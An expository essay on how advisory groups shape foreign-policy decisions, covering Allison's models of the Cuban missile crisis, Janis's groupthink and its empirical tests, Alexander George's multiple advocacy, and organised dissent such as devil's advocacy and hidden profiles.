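Some advisers took the positions one would expect from their jobs. The Joint Chiefs wanted to use force, and Stevenson, at the United Nations, wanted to send envoys. But McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, argued for a blockade that his own generals opposed. His deputy, Gilpatric, agreed with him, while Nitze, also at Defense, supported a strike. Rusk, the chief diplomat, for a time supported bombing without prior negotiation, while his deputy, Ball, wanted a blockade. Acheson, who wanted an immediate strike, held no office.

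The aphorism is therefore a poor guide to officials' views here. Allison had a partial defence, since he claimed it was highly reliable mainly in matters such as budgets and weapons purchases. His example was a dispute over the B-36 bomber, which an admiral called "a bad gamble" and the secretary of the air force praised. He also allowed that people arrive in a post with their own convictions and debts. That is sensible, but it weakens the prediction, because almost any opinion can be attributed to either the post or the person. A budget dispute directly threatens a department's money and status, whereas in October 1962 the officials feared nuclear war, and their departments gave them little guidance on how to avoid one. David Welch, one of the two scholars who introduced the transcripts, also questioned in a 1992 article how far officials' posts explain their views.

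Stephen Krasner had raised a more basic objection in 1972. The president chooses most of the players and can overrule them, so describing policy as the result of bargaining hides his power and excuses him from responsibility for it. The secret assurance about the Jupiters and a plan revealed only in 1987 both support Krasner. According to Rusk's letter, Kennedy had him telephone Andrew Cordier of Columbia University and dictate a statement for U Thant to make, proposing that both sides remove their missiles. Cordier was to pass it on only if he received a further signal, which never came. As far as Rusk knew, only he, Kennedy and Cordier were aware of the plan. The account depends on Rusk's memory alone, nearly 25 years later. If it is true, Kennedy had prepared a public trade that most of his advisers opposed, and he did not need to win them over first.

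### Problems with the models themselves

The models also have logical problems that don't depend on the facts of 1962. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) found it hard to tell two of them apart. They sorted theories of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether the decision-makers share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. The organisational process and bureaucratic politics models could both fall into the category of several decision-makers with conflicting goals, limited rationality and incomplete information.

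Bendor and Hammond thought Allison's rational actor model was far too simple. Its government mostly pursues one goal, makes one choice at one moment and faces no uncertainty. The model also does little to explain how an adversary will respond, which was Kennedy's main worry. Bendor and Hammond show why this matters with a small game. Suppose the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or hold back. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to hold back. But then close inspection is a waste of effort, so the Americans relax, and the Soviets want to install missiles, which makes close inspection worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, and each side does best by being unpredictable. Two entirely rational governments could therefore surprise each other. Allison tested only a weak version of the rational explanation,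 so his work does not show that rational explanations of the 1962 crisis fail.

Bendor and Hammond use Allison's own chess metaphor to criticise his organisational process model. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few permitted moves, yet no one could ever play all the possible games, so simple routines do not necessarily make behaviour simple or predictable. They also argue that organisations can be more capable than the people in them. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same essential component. If each of *n* independent teams has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three teams with an even chance each would give 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

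Allison wrote in 1969 that by "model" he meant no more than a conceptual scheme, and that his accounts of the blockade were exercises in producing hypotheses rather than testing them. When he and the historian Philip Zelikow revised *Essence of Decision* in 1999, they renamed the second model "organizational behavior". Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. The models seem most useful as a list of places to look, since a historian without them might study the ExComm's reasoning closely and never ask what the navy was doing.

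### Outside the Cabinet Room

The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, suggested to Kennedy that the navy should stop ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. By most accounts Kennedy agreed at once and overruled the navy's objections. Allison doubted that the navy had obeyed. On Friday 26 October, sailors from an American destroyer boarded a freighter 180 miles north-east of Nassau, after trailing it since about 10:30 the night before. Working backwards, Allison calculated that the destroyer must have been waiting on the navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. His calculation is some evidence of where the destroyer was, but it does not establish what orders it had. The navy may have resisted, or Kennedy's wish may never have become a definite order.

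McNamara was worried enough to go to the navy's command centre and question Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations. He asked who would make the first interception, whether there were Russian-speaking officers on board and how the navy would deal with submarines. Anderson waved a copy of the navy's regulations and told him it was all in there. He then suggested McNamara go back to his office and let the navy run the blockade. Allison took this scene from a journalist's book, so the wording may be approximate.

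On 27 October American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The ExComm knew the navy might use such charges, but nobody in Washington knew the submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Later accounts differ on how close its captain came to firing it.

Other dangers came from activities that had little or nothing to do with the blockade. The U-2 that strayed over Siberia the same day was on a routine flight to collect air samples, as Welch and Blight note, but Soviet commanders could easily have mistaken it for preparation for an attack. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bomber force, broke with standard practice by sending the order for the highest alert short of war uncoded. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the crisis at the State Department, told a conference in 1987 that Power had done this on his own initiative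 to remind the Soviets of their nuclear inferiority. McNamara, who was there, had not known about it until then.

These incidents are better evidence for the organisational process model than the choice of the blockade is. They also show how a good decision can fail after the group has made it. More debate in the Cabinet Room would not have kept the U-2 on course. McNamara could question the navy about the blockade because he knew it was happening, but he had no similar reason to ask about an air-sampling flight or the coding of an alert. Leaders in his position need to ask how their organisations will carry out a decision and what those organisations are already doing that an adversary might misread. Even then, they may not be able to stop all of it. Washington suspended its sabotage campaign in Cuba during the crisis, but one team had already landed. That team blew up a factory on 8 November,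 while the two governments were still arguing over the removal of Soviet bombers.

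## Groupthink and the evidence that process affects outcomes

Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy and several of the same advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs landing. About 1,400 Cuban exiles went ashore on 17 April 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why such capable men had agreed to such a weak plan. His answer, groupthink, became the best-known theory of how small groups make bad decisions.

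In *Group think*, Janis used "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They become reluctant to judge their leader's ideas harshly. He modelled the word on the vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984* and meant it to sound unpleasant.

### From cohesion to fiasco

Janis thought that groupthink developed in stages, which Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out in full.

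| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Antecedents | A cohesive group. Structural faults: isolation from outside advice, a leader who promotes a favourite option, no habit of methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress: a serious threat with little hope of a better answer than the leader's, and low confidence after recent failures or in the face of a very hard task or a moral dilemma |
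| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, explaining away warnings, stereotyped views of opponents, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects | Too few alternatives, too few objectives, no second look at the risks of the preferred option or at the options already rejected, little search for information, a biased reading of it, and no contingency plans |
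| Result | A lower chance of success |

The antecedents lead to the symptoms by making people seek agreement. Janis believed that someone facing a frightening decision often copes by avoiding it mentally: forgetting warnings, finding excuses for the easiest option and not looking hard for alternatives. Members of a cohesive group can do this together and reassure each other. He considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient, so a close-knit group with an impartial leader and good procedures might escape it.

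Janis's main example of failure was the Bay of Pigs. The new administration had been in office less than three months and was very confident. The CIA officials who had drawn up the plan also did most of the explaining, and few outside experts on Cuba had a chance to examine it. Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, opposed the landing in memoranda but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence. Robert Kennedy, acting as what Janis called a mindguard, took him aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. The group also neglected its contingency plan, assuming that the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains if the landing failed. But the planners had moved the landing site in March, and about 80 miles of swamp and hostile country now lay between the site and the mountains.

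The missile crisis made a tempting contrast with the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy again faced a problem in Cuba with Rusk, McNamara and Bundy advising him, but this time the ExComm's members wrote down rival options and criticised each other's papers. Janis therefore argued that a cohesive group could decide well if it followed a better procedure.

Janis's comparison of the Bay of Pigs with the missile crisis is weaker than it first appears. He wrote before the tapes were public, and they show that the ExComm was less systematic than its members remembered. By the missile crisis, Kennedy had also learned from the humiliating failure at the Bay of Pigs and had eighteen more months of experience as president. The group was cohesive both times, so cohesion cannot explain why one decision was better than the other.

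### Scoring the historical cases

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested part of the theory in 1979 by analysing leaders' public statements from five of Janis's cases. Janis had found groupthink in three of them (the Bay of Pigs, the invasion of North Korea in 1950 and the escalation in Vietnam) but not in the missile crisis or the Marshall Plan. According to Aldag and Fuller, leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies. Contrary to the theory, they were not significantly more negative about the communist states. Tetlock suspected that public statements might not reveal leaders' real opinions of their opponents. This is a reasonable defence, but it also weakens the results that support Janis, since a president may simplify an issue for the public after a subtle discussion in private.

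Clark McCauley examined the antecedents of groupthink in 1989. According to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), McCauley divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first decided, very quickly, that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. It then considered carefully what form the response should take. This fits the tape of 16 October, on which Kennedy already says that the United States will take out the missiles.

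McCauley checked each case for eight antecedents. The six decisions he classed as groupthink had an average of 5.5, and the two others had 4.5. He classed Pearl Harbor as groupthink with three antecedents, but not the Marshall Plan, which had four. Counting Janis's antecedents would therefore be a poor way to identify groupthink. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who pushed an option, and similarity among the members. Cohesion did not predict groupthink.

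McCauley also concluded that group members in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had often complied in public without being persuaded, whereas Janis had mostly assumed that members of such groups came to believe in the plan. The difference matters because a leader can draw out a doubt that an adviser is hiding, as Schlesinger was, but not one the adviser has talked himself out of.

In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues carried out the most thorough of these historical tests. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group from the least to the most typical of it. They sorted the statements to reflect how books and articles portrayed the group behind each of ten decisions, then compared the results with ideal types of good and bad group process. The results agreed with Janis on all seven cases he had analysed. Of three others that he had only suggested,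 Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler matched groupthink, but Gerald Ford's attempt to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. Carter's attempt left eight American servicemen dead and freed no hostages, so the method did not classify a decision as groupthink simply because it ended badly.

Tetlock's team also estimated how strongly each stage of Janis's chain was connected to the next. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the search for agreement, which was strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink, and these were strongly linked to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak, and the team proposed a simpler model without them. Their findings still depend on what historians chose to write, and by 1992 Janis may have influenced some of them.

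Cohesion is hard to judge partly because it depends on who counts as a member of the group. Bertram Raven studied twelve people around Richard Nixon during the Watergate cover-up and found no great affection among them, though all badly wanted to stay close to Nixon. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a group of five who had been on good terms when it mattered. He may have been right about the inner circle, but a theory becomes very hard to disprove if its author can redraw the group after seeing the evidence.

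### What happened in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers assign groups to conditions at random. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave four-person groups a case about an elite school that was short of money and facing a possible teachers' strike. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to press for their own solution. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts in the case. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

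Carrie Leana found much the same in 1985 when she gave student groups 20 minutes to choose which of five employees a company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's, although their members agreed with it less in private. Her cohesive groups, which had worked together for 15 weeks, shared more information and censored themselves less than groups of strangers, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

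In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues argued that these experiments had not reproduced the situation Janis described. Friends do not necessarily see themselves as a group, and a student has little to lose from a bad answer about an imaginary school. The researchers divided 180 students into 60 groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had the members list what they had in common, while the other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they put a video camera in the room and told the students that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training classes.

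Every group had to deal with a factory team whose output had fallen because work piled up at the station of an ageing employee called Joe. On a scale from 1 to 7, hiring more workers scored 1 because the company had none available, and rotating the jobs every hour scored 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

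Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would have expected. Threatened groups that were not cohesive did best, scoring about 1.5 points higher. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat scored as badly as groups with both, so groupthink can be only one of several causes of poor decisions. The symptoms of groupthink did not fit the theory well either, since they were not concentrated in the cohesive, threatened groups, and members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable disagreeing.

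Another problem was that the students in the supposedly cohesive groups did not describe their groups as more cohesive. Turner and colleagues repeated the cohesion exercise with 72 more students and better questionnaires, and this time found a difference. In a third experiment, with 123 students, all the groups were cohesive. Groups under threat made better decisions if the experimenters first told them that background music would probably harm their performance. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is partly an effort to protect the group's good image. The music gave members an excuse for failure, so they had less need to protect that image.

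Esser's review of eleven laboratory studies found fairly consistent evidence that directive leadership narrows discussion, some evidence that poor decision procedures do harm, and little or no support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink. A separate analysis of nine experiments by Brian Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may do harm in larger groups held together by personal liking. Janis was therefore partly right about leadership and procedures but mostly wrong about cohesion, which he considered the central cause.

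In a 1991 study in the Netherlands, Marceline Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would be accountable for their decision, either individually or together. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, took fewer risks and made better decisions than groups that were accountable to no one. In a second study the following year, the effects on how people worked together appeared among men but not women. This is modest evidence that expecting to explain a decision can affect how a group makes it.

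Even the result for leadership needs some caution. Turner and colleagues remark that limiting discussion is not very surprising as a cause of less discussion. Flowers and Leana mostly counted the facts and solutions groups mentioned, but a group that discusses fewer options may still pick the best one, particularly if its leader knows the subject well.

### Groupthink as an all-purpose diagnosis

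Aldag and Fuller thought that Janis had based a very precise causal model on a handful of cases, and that others had then applied it to almost everything. As further reason to doubt the model, Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, cites a role-playing experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in 2000. Two received significant support, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Park called Janis's predictions "only partially correct", which Aldag considered far too kind.

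Defenders of the theory can reply that students playing a role are not deciding whether to invade a country. Janis intended it for decisions under severe stress, which no ethical experiment can reproduce. But he also called for controlled experiments, and his supporters cannot accept only those that support his theory.

The more serious objection is that people who know a decision failed often search for signs that the group wanted to agree, find some, and diagnose groupthink. This can prove very little. Suppose 80% of all government groups show these signs, successes and failures alike. The chance that five fiascoes would all show them is then 33% (0.8⁵), and an investigator who never looked at the successes would think he had found a cause.

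Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer took 88 statements from the official inquiry into the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after its launch in 1986, and found twice as many supporting groupthink as contradicting it. The balance shifted further towards groupthink in the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller replied that any group may converge as it approaches a decision, and that the study had no successful launch for comparison.

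Janis used his term "groupthink" more strictly than many of those who borrowed it, insisting that nearly all the symptoms should be present, along with the antecedents and the defects. In popular use, the word now often means any group process that came before a bad result. Aldag notes that Dominic Cummings, formerly Boris Johnson's chief adviser, used it 15 times in his evidence to Parliament on the British response to COVID-19. Used so loosely, the word explains very little, because readers cannot tell from it which part of the process failed.

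In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newly declassified documents and participants' recollections to challenge the groupthink account of the Bay of Pigs. He argued that Kennedy's political calculations mattered more than group pressure. Kennedy had inherited the plan from Dwight Eisenhower after campaigning for a tougher policy on Cuba. Cancelling it would have exposed him to the charge that he was weaker than Eisenhower and left him to deal with over a thousand angry exiles. Kennedy moved the landing to a quieter place and cut back the air strikes to hide the American role. Both changes made military failure more likely, but they made sense for a president who was mainly worried about political damage.

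Kramer's reading explains well why Kennedy was reluctant to drop the plan, but it explains less well why nobody insisted on checking the escape route, since failure on the beach was also a political disaster. Both accounts can be partly true, but they have different implications for reform. A more open debate would have helped if Kennedy did not understand the military risks, but much less if he understood them fairly well and was more afraid of the political damage from cancelling.

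### Do better procedures bring better results?

Even someone who rejects Janis's explanation of why groups become careless can ask whether careful decisions turn out better. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each for the seven defects, such as considering too few alternatives or failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in decision-making tended to end worse on both measures.

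Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the study had relied on incomplete sources. He focused on the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that newer evidence cast doubt on both the conclusions and the criteria. The original team, Herek, Janis and Huth (1989), replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A changed score for one case would hardly overturn a pattern across 19. But by then historians had learned of the secret missile trade and of Rusk's account of the message prepared for U Thant, neither of which appeared in the early histories. If the account of the most closely studied crisis could change so much, the scores for more obscure ones are probably even less reliable.

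In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow built on the study of the 19 crises to look for the causes of faulty decision-making. They linked it to five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. The last three are groupings of Janis's symptoms, so their link with poor decisions is less informative than that of the first two. Neither similarity among the members nor a recent failure was related to faulty decision-making.

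Schafer and Crichlow (2002) then went beyond the original cases in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 from published case studies and asked 21 foreign policy experts to judge the outcomes. Using regression, a statistical method that relates several possible causes to a result at once, they found that the group's structure and how it handled information were both related to outcomes for national interests and to the level of conflict. The situation the group faced made very little difference.

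Schafer and Crichlow's largest study, the book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covered 39 cases from nine administrations and added leaders' personalities to the analysis. They again concluded that some ways of making decisions limit what policymakers can achieve. Fulton (2010), in *Group Thinking*, praised the statistical work but called the book's title misleading.

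Studies of so few crises leave much doubt about how strongly process affects outcomes. Suppose a study of 19 unrelated crises finds a correlation of 0.5 between good process and good results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, would run from about 0.06 to 0.78, a range that includes both a trivial effect and a very strong one. With 39 crises, it would run from about 0.22 to 0.70. The true uncertainty is larger because crises under the same president share many of the same advisers and habits, so they are not really separate tests.

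Hindsight is another problem, because people who know how an event ended tend to think the outcome was predictable. Having outside experts rate the outcomes helps, since the same person does not score both the process and the result. But the process scores come from histories written by people who already knew the outcome, and these histories, like official inquiries, are likely to record more of a failed group's faults than a successful one's. Raters could work from minutes and memoranda written before the outcome was known, but they would still recognise famous cases such as the Bay of Pigs and know how they ended.

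The choice of cases also limits how widely the results apply. Janis chose famous fiascoes and two famous successes. The later studies covered more ordinary decisions, but they still concerned American foreign policy, where one president can overrule everyone else. Applying the results to a cabinet that must agree collectively, or to officials trying to rescue a bank, requires considerable extrapolation.

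The hardest problem is that crises differ in difficulty. A difficult crisis may disrupt the group's procedure and also make success unlikely, so poor procedure and failure can occur together even if procedure has no effect. Suppose there are 20 easy crises, of which governments resolve 80%, and 20 hard ones, of which they resolve 40%, whatever procedure they follow. If they follow a good procedure in 15 of the easy crises and 5 of the hard ones, they will succeed in 14 of those 20, or 70%. In the other 20, where they follow a poor procedure, they will succeed in only 10, or 50%. Good procedure would appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points even though it had no effect.

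Schafer and Crichlow's finding that the situation mattered little is somewhat reassuring. But a crisis can also be hard because the adversary is unusually determined or every available option is bad, and both are difficult to score fairly afterwards. Random assignment removes this problem in experiments, which makes their finding that a directive leader can narrow a discussion valuable. The claim that a narrower discussion leads to worse results in real crises still rests mainly on the historical comparisons.

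*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (Keller, Yang and James, 2022) dealt with part of this problem. It coded every American case in the International Crisis Behavior data set, a standard catalogue of international crises. After accounting for differences in power and the setting of the conflict, it found that the leader's traits, the structure of the advisory group and the political context still helped explain how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. This is good evidence that the people and arrangements around a president affect what a government does. It doesn't show whether the government chose well, since using less force may be wise in one crisis and a mistake in another.

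## Multiple advocacy, devil's advocates and other forms of organised dissent

Janis worried about advisers who agreed too easily, but American presidents have often had advisers who run rival departments and disagree constantly. Even so, the president may hear only the strongest department's case, or a compromise the departments have already struck. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed turning these conflicts into a balanced debate in front of the leader, a system he called multiple advocacy.

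### How the system works

In multiple advocacy, the leader first makes sure that each serious option has someone to argue for it, and brings in an outsider if no official will. Pfiffner (2005) explains in *Presidential Decision Making* that George wanted the advocates to have similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources as well as different opinions. A defence secretary with hundreds of analysts and a weekly meeting with the president will usually beat a junior diplomat, even if the diplomat has the better argument. The advocates also need enough time to answer each other.

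An official whom George called the custodian-manager keeps the debate fair. The custodian finds extra staff for a weak advocate, opens a second channel when all the news comes from one source, and asks people who did not write a plan to check its assumptions. George gave this job to the president's national security adviser, but thought the adviser could do it properly only by giving up four other tasks: recommending policy, defending it in public, guarding the president's personal power and carrying out decisions. An adviser who recommends an air strike, for example, is badly placed to judge whether the case against it has had a fair hearing.

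In multiple advocacy, the leader listens to the debate and then decides alone. In 1965 Joseph Bower simulated 58 investment committees, each with three Harvard business students, that had to decide unanimously or by majority. Bower recognised that severe conflict could stop a group from agreeing. In a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George suggested that giving a leader the final say might keep the benefits of conflict and avoid deadlock.

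George also listed nine malfunctions that the custodian should look for:

1. Everyone agrees too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond, as Truman's advisers did over Korea.
2. The advisers disagree, but only within a narrow range of options.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. The advisers settle their differences in private and bring the leader a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisers agree that the leader must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him.
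6. The leader depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions, as with the CIA's plan for the Bay of Pigs.
8. An adviser objects to a plan, and the leader doesn't ask anyone qualified to look into the objection.
9. A consensus impresses the leader, who never asks how firm it is or how the advisers reached it.

This list is more useful than a general diagnosis of groupthink because each fault has its own remedy. A second source of information would help with the sixth fault but not the third. But George drew his examples from American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, and admitted he needed a broader range of cases to know where else the system would work.

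### Could anyone do the custodian's job?

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, replied that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but said very little about how its holder would get the power to perform it. George's example of an adviser with a well-defined role was Robert Cutler, who ran the National Security Council for Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had much less influence than a custodian would need.

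Open debate also creates political difficulties. Destler quoted Sorensen's remark that a president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between conflicting advisers. Once a cabinet secretary has staked his prestige on an option in front of his colleagues, the president may hesitate to overrule him, particularly if he has to carry out the decision. Debate also takes time, and George himself thought that a crisis would strain multiple advocacy just when the leader most needed it.

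In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, George (1972) cited more cases in which he thought competing advocates had helped steer presidents away from questionable options, namely the crises over the Formosa Straits in 1954–55, Quemoy in 1958 and Laos in 1961. He also complained that Destler had not weighed the drawbacks of the existing system, in which Henry Kissinger's staff controlled much of the advice that reached Richard Nixon. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain where a neutral custodian would get any influence.

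Later experience has favoured Destler's side of that argument. Daalder and Destler (2019), in *How National Security Advisers See Their Role*, observe that almost every adviser since McGeorge Bundy became a principal player in foreign policy. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, finds few legal limits on how a president defines the job. A former member of Jimmy Carter's staff, writing for USC Dornsife, recalls that he and his colleagues could reach the national security adviser faster than their rivals could reach their cabinet secretaries. The adviser's influence comes from being close to the president, and presidents will often ask someone that close for an opinion.

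Bundy sometimes succeeded in both managing the debate and arguing for a policy of his own. Destler and Daalder (2019) credit him with running an open process during the missile crisis and winning the trust of the cabinet secretaries, although he argued for an air strike himself on 19 October. His relationship with Lyndon Johnson was much less comfortable.

### Vietnam in 1954 and 1965

The best-known comparison of advisory systems is Burke and Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality*, which uses declassified records and interviews to examine the advice Eisenhower and Johnson received when they faced similar choices in Vietnam. In the spring of 1954, communist forces were about to defeat the French at Dien Bien Phu, in the north-west of the country. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed American air strikes to relieve the garrison, but Eisenhower kept out of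 the battle. In July 1965, when South Vietnam's government was close to collapse, Johnson committed American ground troops on a large scale.

Eisenhower said the only way he knew to reach a wise decision was to gather everyone with some responsibility for the matter and "listen to them debate". His formal council had a planning board to prepare its papers, and its meetings included a broad range of officials. A meeting record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that when the director of central intelligence presented an estimate of what would follow the loss of Dien Bien Phu, his audience included the acting budget director as well as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Cutler.

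Kennedy then dismantled much of this system. According to American Foreign Relations' *National Security Council*, the planning board disappeared and the council rarely met, so the adviser mattered more than the council. Johnson inherited this looser arrangement and, according to a John McCone memorandum quoted by Pfiffner, "wanted no more divisions of opinion". Burke and Greenstein conclude that his approach discouraged open exchange but did not stop all disagreement.

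Johnson did hear the case against the war. George Ball, still under secretary of state, argued against McNamara in the debates of 1965. But Ball was known as a devil's advocate, and James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the government, later described how officials "domesticated" such doubters by listening politely and carrying on. According to an account George cites, Johnson shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of the inner meetings for months after he opposed bombing North Vietnam in February 1965. Bundy might have protected these dissenters, but he was recommending the bombing.

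As Schieffer points out in *Advice and dissent*, Burke and Greenstein were judging the quality of the advice rather than whether either president chose correctly. The difference in quality is fairly clear, though Eisenhower's process had faults too. George thought the 1954 debate was vigorous but that no participant had an adequate analysis to argue from. The army chief, Matthew Ridgway, commissioned a study of what intervention would require, but he seems to have submitted it after Eisenhower had decided.

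It is much less certain that the quality of advice explains why Eisenhower stayed out of Vietnam and Johnson went in. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Debate over Intervention at Dien Bien Phu* describes a continuing disagreement about whether Eisenhower wanted to intervene at all. Congress and the allies may have stopped him, or he may have already decided against intervening and used their reluctance as cover. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Francis Bator, Johnson's deputy national security adviser, argues that Johnson escalated in 1965 because he believed Congress would kill the Great Society, his programme of social legislation, if he backed away from Vietnam. If Bator is right, Johnson could have understood Ball's argument and still rejected it. The two presidents also faced different situations, since the war was France's in 1954, but by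 July 1965 Johnson already had tens of thousands of troops in the country.

### From broker to advocate under Carter

In its first two years, the Carter administration came close to George's system. Alexander Moens tested the system in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, using four decisions from that period on a proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran.

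Moens found the basic principles sound but disagreed with several of the rules. The system did not produce a range of options when the advisers more or less agreed, because fair debate does not create disagreement. The custodian could then help by joining the debate, which George had forbidden. Moens also thought the custodian could do some diplomacy and public speaking without much harm.

Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, describes how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, turned from a broker into an advocate. The real damage came when he, as custodian of the process, stopped letting information circulate freely and stopped letting the others take part. This suggests a more realistic rule than George's, in which the custodian may have an opinion but must not make it win by controlling who sees the papers and who attends the meetings. Four decisions under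 one president are limited evidence, but Moens's other recommendation, that a president who wants real debate has to appoint people who disagree, is true almost by definition.

Thirty years after his original article, George reviewed the evidence with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the system unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. Because George was assessing his own proposal, this favourable verdict is not fully independent.

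A group can also have too much dissent. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use "polythink" to describe a group whose members see the situation so differently that the result is conflict, confusion and leaks. Leaders vary in how much disagreement they can use. Pfiffner reports Paul Kowert's view that Eisenhower did best with conflicting opinions, while Ronald Reagan was more comfortable with consensus and a smaller circle of advisers.

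### Assigned critics and real ones

A devil's advocate is much simpler to set up than multiple advocacy, since the leader only has to tell one person to attack the favoured option. Dialectical inquiry is more elaborate, with two subgroups building rival plans on opposing assumptions and then debating them. The ExComm's blockade and air strike groups did something like this on 19 October.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using either one of these two methods or ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups using either form of organised conflict made better recommendations than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. This is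 a serious drawback of organised conflict for a cabinet that must meet again the next morning. In a 1989 follow-up with experienced managers, organised conflict again produced better results, and groups became faster with practice.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supported devil's advocacy over simply giving people an expert's recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent. Relying on an unchallenged expert is a weak standard of comparison, but governments under pressure often use no better method.

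The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. In experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking. After hearing a devil's advocate, participants tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps people find it easy to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker will drop it after the meeting. The experiments measured thoughts rather than the results of real decisions, but they fit Ball's experience well, since his colleagues could treat him as a devil's advocate even though he meant what he said.

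### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also decide badly when nobody is suppressing dissent. Suppose three officials must decide whether to evacuate a town tonight or wait until morning. They all know that the roads are dark and the shelters are not ready, two facts that favour waiting. Each also knows one fact in favour of evacuating tonight that the others don't. The engineer knows the flood barrier is cracking, the forecaster knows the rain will get heavier, and the transport official knows the only bridge will close at midnight. Assume that all five facts matter equally.

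Suppose three officials must decide whether to wait or leave. They all know the same two reasons to wait, and each knows a different reason to leave, so each prefers to wait. If they discuss only what they all know, they will unanimously choose to wait, even though together they have three reasons to leave and two to wait. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can see the best option only when members pool what they know.

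Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose a group has three members, and each has a 40% chance of raising any fact they know. A fact known to all three has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 40% chance. The chance that three such private facts all come up is 0.4³, or about 6%.

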